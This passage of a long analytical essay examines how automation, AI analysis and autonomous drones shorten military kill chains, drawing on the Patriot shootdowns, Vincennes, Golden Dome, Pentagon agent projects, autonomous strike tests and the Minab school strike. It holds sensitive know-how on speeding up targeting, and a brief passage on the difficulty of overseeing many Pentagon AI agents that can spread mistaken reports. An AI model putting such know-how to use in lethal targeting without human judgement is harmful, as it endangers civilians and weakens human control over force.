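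The battery sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. A second, simpler code could have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded that code. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it also lacked headquarters' wider picture of the airspace.

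The crew had about one minute to decide, and it chose to fire. It followed its rules and its training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The time limit was real, but some of the hurry came from a habit of firing early.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. Less than two weeks later, this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. As Hawley describes it, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or forgot,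 so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

Official accounts differ on what the system detected. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that Patriot had classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. His later account better explains how a missile launched at nothing could hit an aircraft. If it is right, examining the F/A-18 more carefully would not have helped, because nobody had been considering it.

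### Why supervision failed

Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was protecting, with eight successes and one probable success. But two of its eleven engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. With that many flights, even one fatal misclassification in every 20,000 was enough to produce two shootdowns.

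The crews were poorly prepared to catch such errors. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but operators' training did not cover the problem. That training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

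The job is also hard for people. A general who asked for Hawley's help described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who has watched a screen all day without intervening must first work out what is happening, which uses up much of that minute. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

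After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. Hawley considers this rule impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before approval can, and says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the rule went untested.

The Army later added checks to the chain of command and taught Patriot operators to question the system's classifications. But in 2013 the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

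### When people misread the screen

People can make the same mistake without automatic fire. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, and Aegis had the correct data, but the crew concluded that the plane was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

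The ship destroyed the airliner seven minutes after detecting it. The inquiry, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, found that the captain had 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Reading an altitude twice to see whether it is rising takes a few seconds. But the ship was also fighting Iranian patrol boats, and the inquiry thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part.

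The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a machine's wrong label, while the Vincennes crew had correct data but acted on a mistaken belief. Keeping a person in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision, even when that person has more than three minutes to make it. An automatic rule to fire only at descending targets would have spared Flight 655, but a badly written automatic rule could bring down many airliners.

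In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, mistook two returning F/A-18s for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at both within about a minute, as Seck (2025) recounts in *Five minutes of chaos*. One missile destroyed an aircraft, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly, but the people on watch didn't know it was down. The Navy still held the captain responsible, because other available information should have stopped him.

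At least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter is suspected of shooting down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which at first suggested a repeat of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, since Kuwait operates Patriot. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the episode, who suspected the fighter and said a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory.

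A later press report blamed a single F/A-18 for all three losses, but Binnie (2026) notes in *Iran conflict 2026* that nobody has corroborated this. If a fighter was responsible, a pilot fired. No evidence has emerged that automation played any part, so the incident shouldn't count as a failure of automatic air defence.

### Why defence is easier to delegate than attack

An incoming missile is easy to identify because very little else flies towards a ship at 1,000 metres per second, whereas a truck in a clearing may be a launcher or a fuel tanker. The enemy also sets the deadline, so the defender can't postpone the decision as an attacker often can.

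The costs of the two possible errors are unequal as well. Suppose that failing to stop a real missile costs L lives and firing at something harmless costs C. Firing then saves lives on average if the chance p that the threat is real satisfies

p > C/(C + L)

The MIT presentation estimates that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, since crews feared chemical warheads, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill 10, a crew should fire at anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being a missile, and at that threshold trusting the machine looks sensible.

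For the Tornado, the same calculation gives a very different threshold of 40 percent. The supposed missile was heading for the battery and might have killed three soldiers, while the aircraft carried two people. The software's record also differed by type of target. It was right nine times out of ten when Patriot crews fired at what it called a ballistic missile, but wrong the only time they fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile. One case proves little, but the army had much less reason to trust the anti-radiation label.

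The threshold was higher still for the Vincennes. An Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark had killed 37 sailors the year before. If the same number of lives were at risk on the Vincennes, and 290 in the air, the captain needed to be 89 percent sure that the aircraft was hostile before firing.

The case for letting a weapon fire without a human decision is strong for a short-range gun on a ship at sea, which can hit little except what is about to hit the ship. The case weakens as the weapon's range grows and more friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, where people who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed. The argument does not extend to destroying launchers before they fire, even if a commander calls that defence, because someone still has to establish that a truck is a launcher.

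### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones are small, fast drones that chase attack drones and destroy them by ramming them or exploding nearby. Ukraine uses them against Russia's Shaheds, which fly at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, or 50 metres per second. The earlier formula can be applied with the same 25-kilometre detection range and 10 seconds for equipment. If the interceptor flies at 80 metres per second and has to hit the Shahed 5 kilometres out, the crew has almost five and a half minutes to decide.

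A person can easily approve an interception in that time, so the Ukrainian rule that someone must verify the target in the final stage is workable. Large raids are harder. If ten Shaheds approach one crew and each interception takes three minutes to fly, the crew can't stop them all by hand. Either more pilots or target lock would solve this.

Ukraine could probably let software choose targets here at less risk than Patriot crews took in 2003, because it has kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since 2022. But its reason for using software this way would be to save labour.

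### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a planned American missile defence system with sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and possibly in orbit. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, estimated its cost at about $185 billion through 2035 (Guetlein, 2026).

The time people have to decide whether to fire at a long-range missile depends on when the defence would intercept it. The missile coasts through space for about 20 minutes, which is long enough for people to confer. Interceptors in orbit could also attack it earlier, while its engines are burning, but a solid-fuelled missile's engines burn for about three minutes. If satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track the launch and an interceptor needs 100 seconds to arrive, 35 seconds remain for a decision.

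Officials have often discussed automation but have said little about who would approve an interception. In March 2025 Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, described a plan to list what operators do at each terminal, work out which data drive their decisions, and write AI algorithms to process those data. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) quotes him as wanting "remotely operated, autonomous-based formations" ready after 2027.

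That August, officials gave no details of what AI would do in fire control, Defense One (2025) reported. Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton made the clearest proposal, which was to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Wald doesn't speak for the government, and his company later won one of the contracts for prototype space-based interceptors.

In written testimony in April 2026, Guetlein said that the shield would "expand decision space" but did not say whether a person must approve each shot. He probably meant that the president would have longer to choose a response if the first missiles never landed. Automating interception could thus give people more time for the graver decision about retaliation.

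In August 2026 Guetlein said operators could choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test*. He said they would move towards full automation as a fight became too fast for them. This is a much weaker commitment than Admiral Cooper's assurance, during the strikes on Iran, that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

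A range of settings would fix the problem Hawley saw in Patriot's all-or-nothing switch, but it could also make the mistake behind the F/A-18 shootdown more likely, because officers would have more settings to track across more weapons. Nobody could adjust the setting during a 35-second window, so commanders would have to choose it beforehand, perhaps in peacetime. Patriot faced more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile in 2003, and in peacetime practically every large rocket launched is carrying a satellite or flying a test.

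## How the three technologies together shorten the time from detection to strike

AI analysis, command software and onboard autonomy speed up different parts of the kill chain, so together they can save more time than any one of them alone. American and Ukrainian forces have reported large time savings from parts of this combination. No publicly known attack has used all three without a human decision, although one company's demonstration came close.

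### Work and handovers

The length of a kill chain is the sum of two kinds of time:

T = Σ wᵢ + Σ hᵢ

Here wᵢ is the time that people, software or weapons spend working on step i, and hᵢ is the handover time, which is how long the case then takes to reach the next step. Handover time includes radio calls, retyping, waiting in someone's inbox and, for a remotely piloted drone, waiting for a lost radio link to return.

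The attack on the launcher took 24 minutes, and the launcher left after 20. That example counted only work, including the weapon's flight, and left out the three handovers between the drone crew, the analyst, the officer and the weapon's crew. If each handover takes 4 minutes, the attack takes 36 minutes. If the weapon is a drone and jamming forces it to circle for 5 minutes until its pilot can see again, the total rises to 41 minutes.

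| Part of the chain | Minutes with old tools | Minutes with all three technologies | Source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 3 | |
| Identification | 8 | 1 | AI analysis |
| Approval | 6 | 6 | |
| Flight | 7 | 7 | |
| Three handovers | 12 | 0.5 | Command software |
| Waiting for the radio link | 5 | 0 | Target lock |
| Total | 41 | 17.5 | |

The time each technology saves doesn't depend on the others, so the savings add up. But the attack succeeds only if it beats the 20-minute deadline. The best pair, AI analysis and command software, cuts the attack to 22.5 minutes, and the launcher escapes. Adding target lock cuts it to 17.5 minutes, and the attack succeeds. An army could therefore see little benefit from the first two technologies it buys and a large benefit from the third.

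The officer still has the full six minutes for approval in this example, but those minutes now make up 34 percent of the total time, up from 15 percent. Anyone who wants a faster attack will therefore try to shorten either the approval or the seven-minute flight next.

An armed drone that was already overhead and chose its own target would save even more time, since it would skip the approval and all the handovers. The speed of that attack would not depend on the command software, so full autonomy would substitute for a fast network in this respect, though the network may still help in deciding where to send the drone.

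### Amdahl's law and the 13 steps

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s gets, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − p), because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

The Air Force has divided command work into decisions to which this formula can apply. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes a 2022 framework that divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in battle management. One is deciding whether an object should become a target. Another, "match effectors", is finding the best available weapon for it. The next is generating courses of action, which was the task in DASH 3.

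Suppose each of the 13 steps takes two minutes, for a total of 26 minutes. Generating options ten times faster would save 1.8 minutes, or 7 percent of the total, and even generating them instantly would save only 8 percent.

If software makes twelve steps ten times faster and leaves one to a person, the total falls to 4.4 minutes, which is 5.9 times faster. The person still takes two minutes, but that is now 45 percent of the total, up from 8 percent. If the twelve steps became a hundred times faster, the person's two minutes would make up 89 percent of the total and be the only delay still worth reducing.

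Handovers between the steps reduce these gains. If each of the 12 handovers takes a minute, the chain starts at 38 minutes, and speeding up twelve steps cuts it to 16.4. Handovers take up 12 of those remaining minutes, so the chain is only 2.3 times faster. A faster network alone also has a limited effect. Even if it eliminated all the handover time, the chain would still take 26 minutes. In a solicitation for "match effectors" software on BidNet Direct, a government contract listing site, officials wrote that current command systems may speed up the movement and display of information but "still foist battle management decision-making on the humans."

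Real steps take different amounts of time. If generating options took 16 minutes, as in DASH 2, and the other twelve steps took four minutes each, cutting the 16 minutes to eight seconds would shorten the chain from 64 minutes to about 48, a reduction of a quarter instead of 7 percent.

The 13 steps also may not happen one after another. DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* lists "facilitate coordination and collaboration" among them, which staff presumably do throughout. Speeding up a step that runs alongside a slower one does not shorten the total time. According to Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, the Air Force measured the speed, scale and accuracy of the kill chain in a 2024 experiment, but Brown gives no times for the separate steps. Until someone publishes those times, the 5.9 figure only illustrates the arithmetic and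 is not a forecast for any headquarters.

### How much faster handovers have become

General Conley described to the Senate the largest American time saving that has both a before and an after figure. Threat warnings reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, which is 400 to 900 times faster. According to Air Force Times (2026), the process had been slow because the intelligence was Top Secret and crews needed a Secret version. A team of nine used AI "bots" to convert the data and deliver it to the crews.

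Somebody used to decide what could safely go into the less secret version, and Conley said the new arrangement put people "on the loop", so part of the time saved came from delegating that decision to the tool. It was probably easy to delegate, since a mistake might expose an intelligence source but would not direct a bomb at anyone. Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool saved many aircraft, though Iran still reportedly destroyed about 24 Reaper drones.

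The evidence on Maven is the number of older systems it replaced, which Stanley put at "six, eight, ten" in September 2026, according to Executive Gov. If a case previously passed through ten systems in turn, keeping it in one system removes nine handovers. There may have been fewer handovers to remove, because analysts may have kept several of the old programs open side by side. Stanley did not say how long any handover took.

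Ukraine has the clearest wartime figure for the speed of a sensor-to-weapon network. Volunteers first built its Delta software as a shared digital map because drone sightings reached the artillery through a series of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time the guns could fire. In *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) quote a battalion chief of staff as saying that the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds has fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

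The figure comes from one officer's recollection rather than a trial, and crews with years of practice would have become faster with any software. It is still useful because the officer specified where the clock starts and stops. It excludes detection and the flight of the shells, so it mostly measures handovers and the gun crew's work. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* instead presented it as the time from detecting a target to hitting it with a drone. That is quite a different claim, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs three minutes just to cover five kilometres.

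In one attack that Méheut and Konovalova watched from a command post, the network shared the target's location much faster than drones could be launched. A red frame on a screen marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a marker appeared at once on the map that every nearby unit could see. It then took minutes to get three attack drones into the air, and the first one missed. The officer sent the location and a video of the attack to two other units so they could try. Méheut and Konovalova also write that Ukraine can spot and hit anything in its "kill zone" within seconds, which must refer to cases where an armed drone is already overhead.

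Some of the steps that feed Delta are already so fast that improving them would hardly shorten the time from detection to strike, which takes minutes. Delta's AI recognises 70 percent of distinct pieces of enemy equipment in 2.2 seconds on average, according to UNITED24 Media. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones, delivers its results to Delta within 12 seconds. Making both steps instant would save about 14 seconds.

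Delta's throughput has grown too. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 200,218 confirmed hits by drones in June 2026, nearly twice the 105,798 in January. The count includes enemy drones shot down, and units have good reason to log everything because confirmed hits earn them rewards. More drones and better record-keeping could explain much of the rise.

Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that Ukraine's Delta system joins every drone, sensor and weapon into one network and added, "Ours does not." About three years into the war, Delta was somewhat less integrated than he described. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* found that it exchanged data with Kropyva, a program popular with Ukrainian artillery units, but that the two were not fully integrated.

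### Agent Network and Swarm Forge

Two Pentagon projects from January 2026 are meant to connect more of the steps from detection to strike. Agent Network covers analysis, planning and handovers, and Swarm Forge covers robots that complete the attack.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The release also says the network does not select or strike targets by itself. It builds on Palantir's command software and on agent-coordination tools from a smaller company, Lumbra. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials want the network to speed up tasks that people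 now coordinate by hand across systems and teams.

If the system works as described, it will shorten both the work and the handovers but not the approval step. By the logic of Amdahl's law, the commander's approval would then account for most of the delay before launch. So far the speed has only been announced in a press release, which does not give the time the same tasks took before or specify whether the quoted seconds include checking an option.

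Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports two kinds of doubt. Vishal Sikka, former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or fragment it produces, and so must fail at tasks that need more. This is a good argument against accepting a model's first answer when asking for a complicated plan, but it applies much less to agents that work in steps and call an optimiser.

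The other, more practical doubt is whether the Pentagon can oversee its agents, which can pass on a mistaken report as quickly as a correct one. An intelligence security official from outside the project said many Pentagon offices were enthusiastically building their own agents. Keeping track of how each one performs is already a major challenge, and the official expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

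DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) describes the solicitation for Swarm Forge, a series of trials for groups of drones. The Pentagon asks companies to fly at least four drones that complete missions autonomously from end to end, including "Find, Fix, Finish", which means locating a target, pinning down its position and attacking it. Officials want "minimal operator intervention" but also "meaningful human command", which could mean that an officer approves every target with one click or that an officer sends the swarm out and waits.

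The Pentagon wants to be able to adjust the recognition software's confidence thresholds during a mission. Lowering a threshold adds false targets, just as it would add wrongly identified people to a list of suspected fighters. If the process from detection to strike is fast enough, the swarm could attack those false targets before anyone noticed that the error rate had changed.

The first public demonstration was much simpler. On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator sent four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the others, and they exploded almost together. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the drones used AI, a defence official did not specify (*U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm*, 2026). The Pentagon chose 25 companies for a larger event in June, according to Jamison's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible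 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026). Lockheed Martin says it succeeded there in both attack and defence, but does not give a hit rate.

A related $100 million competition comes closer to connecting language models directly to weapons. Companies are building software that turns spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm, and later phases extend to finding and engaging targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials want generative AI only to translate the commands, not to control how the drones behave. OpenAI has limited its part to functions such as voice control. Under these limits, the language model would save time in passing orders from the commander to the swarm, and other software would run the attack.

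### Has anyone joined all three without a human step?

Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes the demonstration that comes closest to combining the three technologies, by the American company Scout AI. An operator states an objective in ordinary language. An AI model writes a plan for a ground vehicle and several drones, submits it for approval, and then gives each machine its task. When one drone identifies the target vehicle, the software redirects the others, orders the next actions and assesses the damage.

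This chain includes AI planning, command software and autonomous robots, and it ran on real hardware. A person approves the plan before any drone has found the target, then supervises. In the launcher example, the officer would have as long as necessary to decide whether to approve a search for launchers in a certain area, but would no longer examine the truck before authorising the attack. Scout AI chose the conditions of its own test, which had no enemy to jam the links or hide the target.

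In a Swedish test in January 2026, a BAE Systems drone flew over a snowy range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people set the mission's limits and pressed the button to start it, and a pilot stood by with a working link but never intervened. Detection, ranking and attack all ran on one aircraft, so there were no handovers to shorten. The test is therefore evidence for onboard autonomy but provides little evidence about networks.

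Reports from combat provide weaker evidence. People chose the petrol station that the Russian drone attacked in Zaporizhzhia, though the drone's software may have chosen the tanks there. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats a report that in mid-2024 Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once switched to "Terminator mode". The report surfaced two years later and is unconfirmed. It is compatible with CSIS's finding that Ukraine's AI systems "typically" do not find, select and engage targets on their own, since a single test would not be typical. The report does not connect the drones to AI planning or to a command network.

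The campaign of strikes on Iran used all three technologies. Besides Maven and Claude, The Washington Institute lists Lattice, a program from the company Anduril that combines sensor data and supports autonomous operations. American forces also used LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, in combat for the first time. No published account traces a single target from AI detection through an AI-written plan to an autonomous attack, and Admiral Cooper said that people made the final decisions. DefenseScoop reports that the company Shield AI has since announced software that will let one operator command a group of drones in future versions of LUCAS.

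### What makes the technologies hard to join

American forces use hundreds of systems that different companies built separately. Connecting every pair among 100 systems directly would require engineers to build 4,950 connections. A common standard would reduce that to 100, one for each system, but only if every supplier adopted it.

Software also needs security approval before it can run on military networks, which Stanley said can take up to 18 months. This is partly why the DASH experiments avoided classified data. Under the Pentagon's January strategy, the newest AI models should reach troops within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Officials will have to speed up approvals to meet that target, as a model that waited 18 months would be several generations old. For swarms, the United States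 lacks both the inventory of cheap robots and the doctrine for using them in large numbers, according to the Swarm Forge solicitation.

The most awkward obstacle is that command software needs radio links, whereas onboard autonomy is most valuable where there are none. Links can fail even without jamming. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a summary of a Business Insider report, describes the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone that connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. In a steep dive, the antenna can lose the satellite just before impact. Target lock then completes the attack, but the drone can no longer receive a message that another unit has already destroyed the target, or send back a picture of what it hit. Drones in a swarm could relay messages over short distances, unless the enemy jams those links too.

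In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks. It said that some of the drones lost their signal, then used AI to follow a planned route and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had planned the attack beforehand, so the drones could operate without the network. This worked against parked aircraft, but it would not have worked against a launcher that drove into a clearing after the drones had lost contact.

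## What a person can check in the time that remains

Neither the United States nor Israel publishes how long its officers spend checking each target before an attack. In the few cases where details have emerged, people were usually short of time because of their own side's choices, such as how many targets to attack at once, rather than because the target was about to escape. The worst known error of the Iran campaign was the strike on a school in Minab. A recent satellite picture could probably have exposed the mistake within minutes.

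### Minutes per target

The average time available to check one target is

m = R × W / N

where R is the number of reviewers, W is the number of minutes each of them works, and N is the number of targets they review. Suppose 50 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift on the 1,000 targets that American forces hit on the first day in Iran. Each target would get 50 × 720 / 1,000 = 36 minutes.

A check that only some reviewers can do may get less time than this average. If every target needs a lawyer's opinion and only five of the 50 reviewers are lawyers, they have an average of 3.6 minutes for each legal check.

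CENTCOM has published the number of targets struck, but the formula uses the number reviewed, which is larger because reviewers reject some proposals. If they rejected one in five, they reviewed 1,250 and had about 29 minutes for each. CENTCOM has not released the number of reviewers, their hours or their rejection rate. The rejection rate would be the most informative, because if reviewers never reject anything, either every proposal is sound or they aren't really checking. American policy requires human judgement over the use of force but sets no minimum time for that judgement.

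People can also review targets before the day of the attack. Staff prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance. If the same 50 people had spent sixty eight-hour days on the list, each target would have had 24 hours of one person's time. But a check goes out of date, because a building that held a headquarters in December may hold families in February. Only another look shortly before the attack would reveal the change.

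### What a proper check involves

| Question | What software can speed up | What still takes a person time |
|---|---|---|
| Is this what the list says it is? | Matching pictures, signals and reports of the same place | Judging whether the reports are independent, and whether the object is a decoy |
| How old is the information? | Comparing dates, and comparing old pictures with new ones | Obtaining a new picture if there is none, and deciding what a change means |
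| Who else is there? | Estimating the blast area, counting people in video, listing nearby schools and hospitals | Working out who is indoors, and whether they will be there at the time of the attack |
| Is the attack lawful? | Collecting the evidence, and searching lists of protected sites | Weighing expected civilian deaths against the military advantage |

Checking the age of the information is the most mechanical of these tasks, so it should be the easiest to automate. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage, as the law requires, is probably the hardest to speed up, because the law provides no formula for comparing them.

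A lawful attack may still be a bad idea. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British doctrine, a legal adviser answers whether the force could legally strike the target, and a policy adviser answers whether it should. For example, the attack might divide a coalition or lead local people to stop supplying intelligence. Software could list such risks, but no fixed rule determines how much they matter.

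### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how readily future officers accept wrong advice from a machine. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds to judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

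The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had some university education.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to settle the answer. Cadets followed the AI's advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds that included advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

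Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source was. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when told it was extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases.

The study also measured distrust of algorithms, defined as the share of rounds in which people failed to follow correct advice. The rates were nearly the same, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. Both are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, about 524 rounds should have included such advice, and the analysis covers 516.

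Differences in skill could explain some of the gap in accepting wrong advice. The public scored 52 percent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, while the cadets scored 77 percent. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. But the gap persisted after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training helped, but acknowledge that the experiment can't prove it.

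The experiment is less informative about time pressure, because every test round had a short limit and the published results don't separate the 7-second rounds from the 10-second ones. The conditions may also have made participants look better at catching errors than they would usually be, because half of the AI's advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people accept more errors from a tool that is consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. The remaining mistakes of a better target-finding program could therefore be harder to catch.

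*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software as "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may be automation bias, but an officer who checked carefully and found the software right each time would also have pressed accept. Distinguishing between the two would require a test with planted errors.

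### Twenty seconds for each name

The most quoted figure for a hurried check, about 20 seconds, comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article about Lavender in +972 Magazine. One of Abraham's anonymous sources in Israeli intelligence recalled spending that long on each person the software had marked, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and handling dozens a day. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

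The article and the reply could both be accurate. Neither a rule requiring an independent examination nor one officer's habit shows how long officers spent on each examination on average. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

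If the officer's account is accurate, the officer probably had time for longer checks. Ninety checks of 20 seconds take half an hour, and an eight-hour shift would have allowed more than five minutes for each, unless other work filled the day. The 20 seconds would then reflect what commanders accepted as a sufficient check.

The death toll in Gaza can't show how carefully anyone reviewed Lavender's output. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that five out of six Palestinians killed up to May 2025 were civilians, but it also attributes the toll to Israel's long-standing approach to intelligence and targeting.

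The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, lists Abraham's article in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* among the documents submitted to its hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. The witnesses included researchers and staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that they told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. A 20-second check would be a good example, because it requires a person's approval but doesn't give that person time to learn much.

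### One person, several machines

An operator who has to look after machines as well as approve their targets has even less time for each check. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people work with robots, proposed a simple estimate of how many machines one person can handle:

n = (a + b) / b

Here a is how long a machine can run unattended, and b is how long it then needs the operator's attention. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle ten drones. If each drone also finds a possible target in every cycle, and the operator takes three minutes to check it, b rises to four minutes and the operator can handle only three drones.

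The estimate assumes that people can work without a pause. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel each redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance was clearly worse with 16, and the results suggested that it deteriorates once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. At that limit, the operator in the example could handle seven drones without target checks and two with them. Better displays may have raised these numbers since then, but they would help less with the checks, because much of a check is thinking about the evidence.

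### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg report on an internal Pentagon investigation, puts the toll at 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. An initial American inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible, according to the commentator Brian Hudson, but the Pentagon has not published a final conclusion.

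The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite pictures showed that walls now separated it from the compound, that it had its own entrances, and that a playground and sports markings had been visible for years.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who described the unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. According to their account, relayed in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, American databases still identified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed some of the changes at the site as early as 2019, but the observations went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people preparing the attack may therefore never have seen them.

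The officials also said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and they pointed to cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame.

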